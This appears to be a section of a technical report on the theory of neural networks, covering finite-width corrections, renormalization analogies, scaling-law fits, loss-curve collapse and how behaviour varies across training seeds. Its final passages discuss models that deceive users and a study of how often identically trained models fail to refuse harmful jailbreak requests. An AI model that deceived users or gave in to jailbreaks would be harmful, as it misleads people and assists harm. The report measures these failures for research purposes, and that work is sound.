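For a plain network at its starting point, the error of the wide limit depends on depth divided by width. Consider a network with ReLU units and $L$ hidden layers of width $N$, whose starting weights are Gaussian with variance $2/N$, a standard choice. Feed in one input, and let the *size* of a layer be the sum of its squared activations. Passing through a layer multiplies the size by a random factor

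$$\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(g_i)^2$$

where the $g_i$ are independent Gaussian numbers with a variance of 1. Since $\phi(g)^2$ has an average of $1/2$ and $\phi(g)^4$ has an average of $3/2$, the factor has a mean of 1 and a variance of

$$\frac{4}{N}\left(\frac{3}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\right) = \frac{5}{N}$$

The layers contribute independent factors, so the relative variance of the size after $L$ layers is

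$$\left(1 + \frac{5}{N}\right)^L - 1 \approx \frac{5L}{N}$$

At a width of 1,000 and a depth of 10, this is 0.051, so the size typically varies by 23% from seed to seed. At the same width and a depth of 100, it typically varies by 80%, and the fixed-kernel approximation is poor. In a plain network with the shape of the largest GPT-3 model, 96 layers of width 12,288, it would vary by about 20%. Boris Hanin and Mihai Nica proved in 2019 that the same ratio of depth to width controls how much the tangent kernel of a plain ReLU network varies between seeds and moves during training.

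Like the Knudsen number, depth divided by width is a small parameter that researchers can calculate before an experiment. But a small value does not guarantee that a trained network is close to the fixed-kernel limit, because whether it is close also depends on how the output is scaled and on the amount of data.

GPT-3 and other modern language models are not plain networks. They are *residual* networks, in which each layer adds a correction to a running total instead of replacing it:

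$$x_{l+1} = x_l + c\,F_l(x_l)$$

where $F_l$ is the calculation in layer $l$. If $c$ is $1/\sqrt{L}$, each layer adds only about $4/(LN)$ to the relative variance, through the chance overlap between its correction and the running total. Over $L$ layers this comes to $4/N$, whatever the depth. Other effects change the number somewhat, but at a width of 1,000 the size varies by less than 10% between seeds, even in a network with a thousand layers.

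The choice of $c$ also affects the limit of infinite depth. With $c = 1/\sqrt{L}$, the running total wanders randomly from layer to layer, while with $c = 1/L$ it changes smoothly. Simon and colleagues report that the two choices give qualitatively different solutions in realistic networks such as transformers, and that it is not yet clear which is more important to study. They use the name *Discretization Hypothesis* for the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Finding a general benefit of finite size that no infinite network can provide would refute it.

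### Renormalization along depth

The wide limits average over units but do not produce a sequence of increasingly coarse descriptions. Full renormalization needs a direction along which the description becomes coarser, and the earliest well-known attempt used depth.

In 2014 Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab studied *restricted Boltzmann machines*, networks that learn a probability distribution by linking visible units to hidden ones. In Kadanoff's general form of coarse-graining, a rule gives the probability of each coarse arrangement of spins, given the fine one. Mehta and Schwab showed that a Boltzmann machine provides an exact rule of this kind if it reproduces the distribution of its training data perfectly. They then trained a stack of these machines on simulated Ising magnets of 40 by 40 spins, with hidden layers of 400, 100 and 25 units. After training, many hidden units depended on compact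 patches of the magnet, much like block spins.

The mathematical result is weaker than the phrase "exact mapping" in their title suggests. Kadanoff's condition requires only that the probabilities of the coarse arrangements add up to one. A rule that replaces every block with a coin toss also meets this condition, even though it discards everything about the magnet. The experiment is more informative, but a magnet already has a length scale and local interactions, so the result does not show that a network trained on text would find an equivalent.

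A different use of depth has had more practical value. When two slightly different inputs pass through a very wide plain network with random weights, each layer multiplies the squared difference between them by a factor $\chi$, which depends on the variance of the weights. If $\chi$ is 0.9, only 0.5% of the squared difference remains after 50 layers, so the network produces nearly the same output for both inputs. If $\chi$ is 1.1, the squared difference grows 117-fold, as long as it remains small. The difference behaves like an irrelevant coupling in the first case and a relevant one in the second. In 2017 Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues confirmed that plain networks could learn to recognise handwritten digits only if information about the input reached the last layer. The best initial weights therefore have a variance that makes $\chi$ close to 1.

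Kevin Grosvenor and Ro Jefferson later wrote the internal activations of such networks as a field theory and calculated corrections in powers of depth divided by width. Greenspan and colleagues point out that this theory describes plain and recurrent networks before training. It does not describe training or the final output, and it is not clear how to extend it to transformers.

### Renormalization along the eigenvalues

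A second kind of field theory treats the network's whole output function as the field. For an infinitely wide network, the negative logarithm of the function's probability contains only products of two outputs, like the $\phi^2$ term in the theory of magnets. James Halverson, Anindita Maiti and Keegan Stoner calculated the extra terms that appear at finite width. If the weights are independent, a term with $r$ outputs has a factor of $1/N^{r/2-1}$, where $N$ is the width. At a width of 1,000, this factor is one thousandth for four outputs and one millionth for six. They tested the method on networks with one hidden layer and random weights. Once training makes the weights depend on one another, the terms may not shrink in this way.

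In 2024 Jessica Howard, Maiti, Jefferson and Ringel used the eigenvalues of the kernel as the scale. They started from a Gaussian process fitted to data and removed the patterns with the smallest eigenvalues one at a time. Ringel explains the result simply: patterns that the network cannot learn act as extra noise in the data. If the original noise has variance $T$, then keeping only the first $m$ patterns gives an effective noise of

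$$T_m = T + \sum_{k>m} \lambda_k$$

With $n$ training examples, the network learns a fraction of about $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k + T_m/n)$ of pattern $k$. Suppose $\lambda_k = 1/k^2$, the noise is 0.01 and there are 1,000 examples. The fraction falls to one half at about pattern 270, and the patterns beyond it raise the noise from 0.01 to 0.0137. A calculation that ignored those patterns would put the halfway point at about pattern 316.

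The calculation assumes a fixed kernel and high-dimensional inputs, so that the unlearnable patterns are only weakly linked to the rest. According to Greenspan and colleagues, it predicts the power law by which error falls as the amount of data grows, for many real-world data sets.

Unlike renormalization in physics, though, the approach does not rescale after removing patterns. Ringel also points out that an eigenvalue's place in the list is not a true momentum, because the inputs to a network have no equivalent of uniform space. Gorka Peraza Coppola, Moritz Helias and Ringel later extended the approach to weakly nonlinear networks trained on data with power-law statistics, and found a form of universality when data are plentiful.

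The eigenvalues often follow a power law, which leaves no gap between important and unimportant patterns. In the example above, the eigenvalue of pattern 270 is less than 1% larger than that of pattern 271. The cutoff depends on the noise and the number of examples. The blog Fruit of Preterition proposes looking for a real gap. Its method would group inputs, or weights, that interact strongly through the tangent kernel, and count the groups from a gap in the eigenvalues of a related random walk. This is so far only a proposal, but a missing gap would at least be a sign that the grouping is unreliable.

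### Coarse-graining the training process

*Renormalizable Spectral-Shell Dynamics as the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws* (Zhang, 2025) allows the kernel to change during training. Zhang sorts the error into bands by eigenvalue, with each band spanning a fixed ratio. As the kernel changes, error moves between patterns. Zhang proves that movement within a band leaves the band's total squared error unchanged, so that total can fall only through learning or exchange with other bands.

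The rest depends on two assumptions. One is that the exchange between bands reduces to a net flow across their boundaries, with a negligible remainder. The other is that error moves through the eigenvalues at a rate $c\lambda/t$, for some constant $c$. If the starting error varies as $\lambda^{-a}$, the loss then falls as $t^{-(1+c)(1-a)}$. With $a = 0.5$, a fixed kernel ($c = 0$) gives $t^{-0.5}$, and a changing kernel with $c = 0.5$ gives $t^{-0.75}$. Zhang chooses this rate because measured loss curves are close to power laws, so the power law in the result is partly assumed. Zhang does not measure the flow between bands in a trained network.

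*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) needs fewer assumptions about the flow because it studies a much simpler system, the *deep linear network*. Each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so the output depends on the product of the matrices. Many different sets of weights give the same product. Under certain conditions on the data, the product's strengths along a few independent directions are enough to describe the trained network.

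Suppose the training penalises large weights by adding $\beta$ times the sum of their squares to the loss. For one hidden layer and suitably scaled inputs, the loss for a direction that has strength $s$ in the network and $\eta$ in the data is, up to a constant,

$$s^2 - 2(\eta - \beta)s$$

The minimum is at $s = \eta - \beta$ if $\beta$ is below $\eta$, and at zero otherwise. With data strengths of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3 and a penalty of 0.4, the network learns the first two directions and ignores the third. Each direction appears at its own threshold, as magnetisation does at a critical temperature. In deeper linear networks, it appears with a jump. The numerical experiments agree with the formulas, and Ladewig and colleagues find some signs of similar behaviour in nonlinear networks.

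Wang and colleagues obtain an exact closed description of training for a nonlinear network, though a very small one. It has one input, 240 ReLU units and 720 weights (counting each unit's *bias*, a constant $b$ added to its input). The training data are just three examples. Units that are active on the same examples form a group, and within a group every unit obeys

$$\frac{da}{dt} = pw + qb, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = pa, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = qa$$

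where $p$ and $q$ depend on the current errors and are the same for the whole group. The product $aw$ therefore changes at a rate $p(a^2 + w^2) + q\,wb$. Averaging over the group gives an equation that contains only averages, and five such averages are enough for each group. With three groups, 15 numbers reproduced the outputs of the 720-weight network to about one part in $10^{13}$, while predictions from a fixed kernel drifted away. In further tests with widths from 60 to 1,920 and 36 seeds for each, the differences between finite networks and the infinite limit shrank as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

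The description holds only while no unit switches on or off for any of the three examples, and the simulation covers a short period in which none does. The description also requires ReLU or similar units. Wang and colleagues do not claim an equivalent for the smooth activation functions used in many language models.

They also prove a limit on this compression. The 15 averages predict the outputs on the three training examples but not on other inputs. The network's output, plotted against its single input, is a line with up to 240 bends, each with a position and a change of slope. Any smooth and exact summary of the whole function therefore needs at least 480 numbers, two-thirds the number of weights.

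Ringel reaches a similar conclusion by a more general argument, called the explainability paradox. If a few easily solved equations gave all the outputs of a network trained on a particular data set, solving them would replace training and produce a good classifier with almost no computation. Ringel considers this highly unlikely. The argument counts against a simple theory of everything a network outputs, but not against simple laws for a few averages, such as the loss.

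## Regularities in training loss and learned representations

The best-tested simple laws for neural networks concern the loss. A language model's loss on a token is $\ln(1/p)$, measured in *nats*, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half and 6.9 nats for one in a thousand.

### A formula for loss

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, and fitted their losses with

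$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because the next word is not always predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few weights and too little data. The formula depends on how many weights a network has, but not on their values.

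Like viscosity, the five constants come from measurement. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a published chart and fitted the constants again. (The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have no connection with the critical exponents of the same names.)

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit, with standard error |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
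| $A$ | 406 | 482 (125) |
| $\alpha$ | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| $B$ | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| $\beta$ | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |

With the refitted constants, a model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion training tokens should have a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53. With ten times as many weights and tokens, the loss should fall to 2.13. Developers use such formulas to plan large training runs from small ones.

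The original constants were off mainly because the fitting software stopped too early, which also made them look far too precise. If the computing budget grows by a factor of $k$, the best model size grows by $k^a$, where $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for $a$. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and estimated $a$ at 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02. A later refit in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) gives about 0.50, with a range about forty times wider than the original. The practical advice to increase weights and data in equal proportion still holds.

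Despite the large errors in $A$ and $B$, the formula predicts well within the range of model sizes used to fit it. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, fitted it to models with 50 million to 1.5 billion weights, leaving out one training run at a time. For AdamW, the standard *optimizer* (the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights), $A$ was 4,966 with an error of 4,612. But $A$ and $\alpha$ rose and fell together, so $A/N^\alpha$ stayed almost the same over the range of sizes they had trained. In the language of sloppy models, the data fix one stiff combination of $A$ and $\alpha$ but leave another sloppy, so the exponent itself is poorly known.

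### What sets the exponents

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues wrote that no theory could reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings, though they noted recent progress. That progress includes a theory in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) that predicts the data exponent from two properties of the text.

The theory starts from how far back in a text a model can usefully look. Suppose the correlation between tokens $n$ places apart falls as $n^{-c}$. In a sample of $D$ tokens, the random error in a measured correlation is about $1/\sqrt{D}$, so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance

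$$n^* \propto D^{1/(2c)}$$

Suppose also that knowing the previous $n$ tokens leaves an uncertainty about the next one that approaches its minimum as $n^{-\gamma}$. Putting $n^*$ into this gives

$$L - L_\infty \propto D^{-\gamma/(2c)}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss with unlimited data. For TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, $\gamma$ is 0.325 and $c$ is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. Ten times as much text should let the model look 3.7 times as far back and cut the excess loss by 35%. For a set of Wikipedia articles the predicted exponent is 0.141. Transformers trained on each collection agreed with these values to within the errors.

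Cagnetta and colleagues get $\gamma$ from the losses of a trained model, so the prediction is not made entirely in advance. Their tests also reach back only a few tens of tokens, while large commercial models can use 100,000 or more. And the theory assumes that a network quickly learns everything within its reach, which they expect to be false for shallow networks and kernel methods. They suggest that networks that do learn this way form a universality class, sharing exponents on any given dataset but differing in the coefficients. This would be a weaker universality than Kadanoff's. Magnets and fluids fall into a few classes according to their dimension and symmetry, but here every collection of text could have its own exponent.

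Scaling laws may not require power laws in the training text. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers on random walks through a random network of about 8,000 points, which contains no power laws. The loss still fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 1.03, and as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75. They then trained transformers on text from simpler and simpler language models. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

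That 0.5 is far from Cagnetta and colleagues' 0.14 to 0.19, and the text may not be the only reason. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving $E$ out of the fit can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Even a small error in $E$ changes the fitted exponent, much as a small error in the critical temperature does for a fluid. With unlimited data, the refitted formula gives losses of 2.174 for 1 billion weights and 1.978 for 10 billion. Setting $E$ 0.05 lower would reduce the exponent calculated from these two losses from 0.35 to 0.29.

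Evidence is mixed on whether the optimizer changes scaling exponents. Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, studied a single layer that learns to copy a fixed teacher. They split the loss into a part that shrinks as the weights grow and a part caused by weights pointing in the wrong direction. Under plain gradient descent with small batches, both parts fall with an exponent of about 1/3. Under Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, the exponents are 0.48 and 0.08. But when the learning rate is tuned for each amount of data $D$, the total loss falls as $D^{-1/3}$ for every optimizer they tested. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the optimizer did change the exponent for model size in a model with fixed random features, from 0.12 with gradient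 descent to 0.31 with a more elaborate method. Both results can be right, since the first concerns data and the second concerns model size.

Neither toy model settles what happens in a language model. Volkova and colleagues fitted five optimizers separately and got data exponents from 0.24 to 0.38, but the fits were too unstable for the differences to mean much. They recommend using the same exponents for all optimizers and rescaling $N$ and $D$ by a factor specific to each one. The choice between separate and shared exponents affects forecasts. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fits AdamW and a newer optimizer, Muon, separately, and predicts from the two curves that Muon will lose its advantage by 7 billion weights. That prediction depends on the same constants that Volkova and colleagues found unstable.

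Architecture can matter too, at least outside language. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) cites work in which networks that predict the forces between atoms had steeper power laws when their designs had the right symmetries built in.

Scaling exponents for training loss agree far less closely across studies than critical exponents do. Experiments on fluids and magnets agree on $\nu$ to within 1.6%. For models trained with AdamW, Volkova and colleagues report an exponent for model size of 0.49, while *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports 0.16. The two studies used different data and designs, and the fits are unstable, so the gap doesn't refute a power law within either study. But it does mean that developers can't assume an exponent fitted to someone else's models will hold for their own.

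An exponent can also change within one system. In *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated the error of two simple kinds of network that learn from noisy examples. In one typical case with a weak penalty on large weights, the error first falls as the inverse square root of the number of examples, then rises as the network begins to fit the noise, and later falls again as the inverse of the number of examples. A researcher who saw only the first stretch would have no warning of the rise, just as someone who measured a long Ising chain only at millimetre lengths, where it looks magnetic, would have no warning that the magnetism disappears at longer lengths.

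### Loss curves that coincide

Guggenheim put eight fluids on one curve by rescaling their temperatures and densities. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, did something similar with the whole course of training. They trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million weights to predict either chess moves or small images, piece by piece. Each model trained for the time $t^*$ that makes the best use of computation at its size. They then plotted

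$$\ell(x) = \frac{L(x\,t^*) - L_0}{L(t^*) - L_0}$$

where $x$ is the fraction of training completed and $L_0$ is the estimated loss that no amount of computation can remove. After this rescaling, the curves for all sizes nearly coincide.

Qiu and colleagues compared the remaining spread between the rescaled curves with the variation between five random seeds. With a constant learning rate, the two were about equal. When the learning rate decreased to zero, as it does in most real training, the rescaled curves of different models differed by less than the losses of identical models trained with different seeds. This was true for up to the last half of training.

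Part of that closeness is built into the method. Dividing by a run's own final loss forces every curve to end at exactly 1 and cancels any good or bad luck that lasts from the middle of the run to the end. The collapse is still informative, because it fails when the settings are wrong. One test used the same learning rate at every width instead of adjusting it by the maximal update parameterization. The final losses of the smaller networks hardly changed, but the curves separated.

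For a constant learning rate, the collapse follows from the scaling law. Suppose the loss of a model with $p$ weights after $t$ tokens is $L_0 + t^{-\mu} + p^{-\nu}$, in suitable units. The best use of computation keeps the data term at a fixed multiple $r = \nu/\mu$ of the size term, so

$$\ell(x) = \frac{r x^{-\mu} + 1}{r + 1}$$

and the number of weights has dropped out. With a decreasing learning rate the curves are no longer power laws. Qiu and colleagues explain why they still coincide with a simple model of the random noise in training, in which the schedule distorts the curve by the same factor at every size.

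*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion weights. The curves coincide if three settings match across sizes: the number of tokens per weight, the learning-rate schedule, and the fraction of the run over which AdamW in effect averages its updates. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models do not coincide, because these settings differed between sizes. Bergsma and colleagues also used the collapse to spot a numerical fault while training a model with 1.8 billion weights. The model's curve left the common one well before the loss itself began to rise.

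### The edge of stability

The toy network from the start of this report, with the loss $(2\theta - 6)^2$, illustrates another regularity. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight's distance from 3 by $1 - 8\eta$, where 8 is the curvature of the loss. If $\eta$ is above 0.25, every step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. In general, gradient descent on a loss with constant curvature is stable only if the curvature is below $2/\eta$.

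A real network has a different curvature in every direction, and the largest is its *sharpness*. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when a network trains on all its data at every step, its sharpness rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays there. At a learning rate of 0.01, for example, it settles near 200. They called this the *edge of stability*, and Simon and colleagues reproduce it for three architectures. We can therefore use the learning rate to predict where a network's sharpness will settle, without knowing the values of its millions of weights.

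Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2022 why the sharpness stays near $2/\eta$. Above that value the weights begin to oscillate, and the oscillations push the network towards regions where the loss curves less. Nobody has explained quantitatively why the sharpness rises in realistic networks. The number 2 is specific to plain gradient descent. For Adam with its usual settings, a suitably adjusted sharpness settles near $38/\eta$, and with small random batches the sharpness usually stays below the edge.

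### One path for many networks

Jialin Mao and colleagues, who include Transtrum and Sethna, compared networks during training by their predictions instead of their weights. A network that sorts 50,000 images into ten classes produces 500,000 probabilities, which together define one point in a space with 500,000 dimensions. Training moves this point from near where every class is equally likely towards the correct answers. In a 2024 paper they tracked more than 2,000 training set-ups, with different architectures, sizes, optimizers and starting weights. The paths all lay close to one surface with only a few important dimensions. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones, but faster. Of the choices Mao and colleagues varied, only the architecture made a clear difference to the path.

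Some agreement was inevitable because all the networks were trained towards the same answers, but even networks that started from very different predictions reached those answers along a similar surface. In 2025 Mao and colleagues derived the effect for linear networks, where it depends on how quickly the eigenvalues of the data's correlations fall off, how large the correct outputs are relative to the starting weights, and how long training lasts. Sloppy models show the same pattern and have the same weakness. The distance between two networks is an average over images, so two networks that disagree completely about five images in 50,000 are at almost the same point.

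### Similar images and similar representations

Separately trained networks can also produce nearly identical outputs. In 2024 Huijie Zhang and colleagues trained diffusion models with different architectures on the same data, and the models generated nearly identical images from the same noise. Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two models on non-overlapping halves of an image collection. With enough images in each half, the two models also generated nearly identical images from the same noise. With too few images, each model reproduced images from its own training set. These results are good evidence for the shared-behaviour claim, but only for images like those in the training data.

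Researchers have looked for similar agreement between networks' *representations*, the activations that an input produces inside them. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues gave vision models about a thousand pictures and gave language models the captions, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model's representations. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a common representation of the world. The agreement was still modest, with the highest scores around 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours and chance gives about 0.01.

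How much convergence there is depends on how one measures it. One common measure takes every pair of inputs, multiplies their activations together, and compares the resulting tables for the two networks. For networks of width $d$ with random activations that have nothing to do with each other, the score on 1,000 inputs is about

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1000/d}$$

which is 0.09 at a width of 100 and 0.91 at a width of 10,000. In a wide network, the activations for different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so any two such tables look alike. Larger models could therefore seem to converge just because they are larger.

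When Fabian Gröger and colleagues corrected for such effects in 2026, most of the apparent convergence disappeared for measures that compare whole representations, but networks still matched in which inputs were close neighbours. This supports a narrower claim than Huh and colleagues' hypothesis. Similar performance also doesn't guarantee similar representations. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* reports that the choice of optimizer changes how a language model's representations scale with its size, even when the loss is the same.

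### What loss says about behaviour

Average loss can hide a rare error, as with the twin networks at the start of this report. If a change to a language model raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in a million and leaves the rest unchanged, the average loss rises by only 0.000005. Five nats is a factor of 148 in probability, enough to take the right token from 90% to 0.6%. If answers are 500 tokens long and each contains at most one such token, one answer in 2,000 is affected. In that answer, the model might give a dangerous dose or reveal a password. Yet by the refitted formula, a model with 70 billion weights could offset the rise in average loss with 0.02% more weights. The rise is also far smaller than the typical error of a scaling-law fit, which is about 0.003 in the AdamW fit of *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, so measuring average loss would not reveal the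 change.

Loss is more informative about common skills, but the relationship can be far from linear. Suppose a model must get 20 steps right to solve a problem. If its accuracy on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of solving the problem triples, from 12% to 36%. On a test made of such problems, a steady improvement in loss can look like a sudden jump in ability.

In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho examined published results to see how often scores on particular tasks follow a smooth trend that one could extrapolate. The scores did so in only 39% of cases. In the others, scores stayed flat and then jumped, got worse with scale, or were too noisy to show a trend. Small changes, such as measuring the loss on a different collection of text, could alter the trend or reverse a comparison between two training sets.

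More encouragingly, in December 2025 Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple predicted scores on several popular tests from the amount of computation, without using loss as an intermediate step. In models with up to 17 billion weights, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law in the amount of computation when the number of tokens per weight was held fixed. Like the collapse of loss curves, this law holds for a family of models trained by one recipe.

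In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the training data determine how a model's loss on one collection of text relates to its loss on others and on test tasks. Model size, optimizer settings and even large differences in architecture had little effect on this relationship. Two models with the same loss can therefore perform differently on a task because they learned from different text. Companies also train their models further before release, to make them follow instructions and refuse some requests, and the formula for $L(N, D)$ does not cover that stage.

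An alternative is to build the macroscopic variable from the test scores themselves. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each test $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $s_b$, and fitted

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

to the results of many models on many tests. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit more capable should score 73%. This puts models on a common scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests, and it needs no information about loss, size or training data. It works because scores on different tests tend to rise together. In an earlier analysis of about 100 language models, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single number accounted for about 80% of the variation in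 their scores.

A capability index predicts what a model can do on tests like those used to build it, but it may not predict whether a model that knows the right answer will give it. Two models with the same index could differ widely in how often they deceive users, because the scores used to build the index need not depend on deception.

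## How much behaviour varies between networks trained alike

When two models differ in something like how often they deceive users, the cause may be their training or chance. Researchers can separate the two by training the same network several times with different seeds, which tests the insensitivity claim directly. If a behaviour changes when only the seed does, it can't be predicted from the *recipe* (the data, architecture and training settings) alone.

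### Equal scores, different rules

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same *pretrained* weights, the result of a long first stage of training on general text. They differed only in the starting weights of a small added layer and the order of the examples.

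Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new sentences of the usual kind, and any two copies gave the same answer about 93% of the time. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. Some of these tests swapped subject and object. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0% to 66%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the worst copies were consistently applying a wrong rule, probably that a sentence follows from any other sentence containing the same words.

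The copies performed fairly consistently on five of the test's six main categories, so the sentences' unfamiliarity does not explain the spread by itself. They disagreed where grammar and word overlap pointed to different answers, which rarely happens in the training data. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, a 2023 follow-up, describes evidence that the copies form two groups. Those that used grammar and those that used word overlap lie in separate regions of weight space, with a ridge of higher loss between them.

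D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this problem a general name. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many different networks that do equally well on data like the training data. Two weights are enough to illustrate it. Let the output be $\theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is a clue from grammar and $x_2$ a clue from word overlap. In every training example both clues equal 1 and the correct answer is 1, so the loss is $(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)^2$. Its gradient is the same for both weights, which therefore move by equal amounts and keep their original difference. If they start at $a$ and $b$, they end at

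$$\theta_1 = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}, \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{1 - a + b}{2}$$

Starting values of 0.3 and −0.5 lead to final weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If we swap the starting values, the final weights swap too. Both networks have a loss of zero. But for a sentence with plenty of word overlap and no support from grammar ($x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$), the first network outputs 0.1 and the second 0.9. The outputs differ because the training data determine only the sum of the weights, while their difference depends on the seed.

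D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar kind of failure. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did help to predict cancer in the training images, so the defect came from the data. One would expect every seed to produce it, and testing one network would reveal it. Underspecification instead produces networks with different defects, so a test of one network may not apply to another.

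D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by varying choices that didn't affect the networks' ordinary score, such as the random seed, and then running stress tests aimed at particular requirements. They found it in every application they examined, including medical imaging, language and predictions from health records.

### Steady averages and unsteady answers

BERT is small and old by current standards, and McCoy and colleagues repeated only its last stage of training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated all of pretraining for language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. Accuracy on standard tests was generally consistent across seeds, as average loss is. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size. The training loss, a macroscopic variable, had spiked in both, which gave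 some warning.

The individual answers agreed much less well. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, that means agreeing on

$$0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 62.5\%$$

of the questions. This sounds like strong dependence on the weights, but two models that knew the same half of the answers and guessed the rest would also have a $\kappa$ of 0.5. Models this small guess a lot, so the figure doesn't reveal how much they had learned different things.

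Chance in the choice of test questions can also look like variation between networks. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this effect from real differences between networks, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a test of whether sentences are paraphrases. The smaller model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but with an unlimited supply of questions it would have been only about 0.21, so the runs were nearly equivalent. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation came from real differences between runs.

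Larger models don't always vary more. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares average test scores across three training seeds. When the training text was a random sample of a larger collection, the standard deviation, depending on the collection, was 0.41 or 0.56 points for models with 1.34 billion weights and 0.09 or 0.03 points for models with 3.33 billion. A standard deviation estimated from three runs can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, but the drop is large. For one of the collections, drawing a different random sample of text changed the larger model's score by about 0.45 points, five times as much as changing the training seed.

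Narrower measurements remain less reliable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes models with 3 billion weights that were trained on artificial data and then on ordinary text. The extra stage changed the results in the same direction for every category of practical task with all three seeds, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. Fine-tuning can add variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the fine-tuning seed moved scores about twice as much as the 3.4 points expected from the choice of test questions. Many comparisons between training recipes use only one run of each, so a difference of a few points may be luck.

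Refusals provide a closer test of behaviour that matters for safety. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 pretrained models with 1 billion weights each, covering 25 collections of text with three pretraining seeds for each. They gave every model the same safety training in two separate runs, then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 harmful requests. The correlation between two models' failure rates was 0.984 when they came from the same pretraining run, 0.811 when they came from runs on the same text with different seeds, and 0.779 when they came from runs on different text. The pretraining seed therefore affected which requests a model refused much more than the choice of text did.

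The choice of training text accounted for about 49% of the variation in the overall failure rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, though all three estimates are rough. So the rate, which is the more macroscopic variable, is also closer to being predictable from the recipe, but it is still far from fixed. If one trains a single model on each of two collections of text, the collection that is worse on average produces the model with the lower failure rate 23% of the time.

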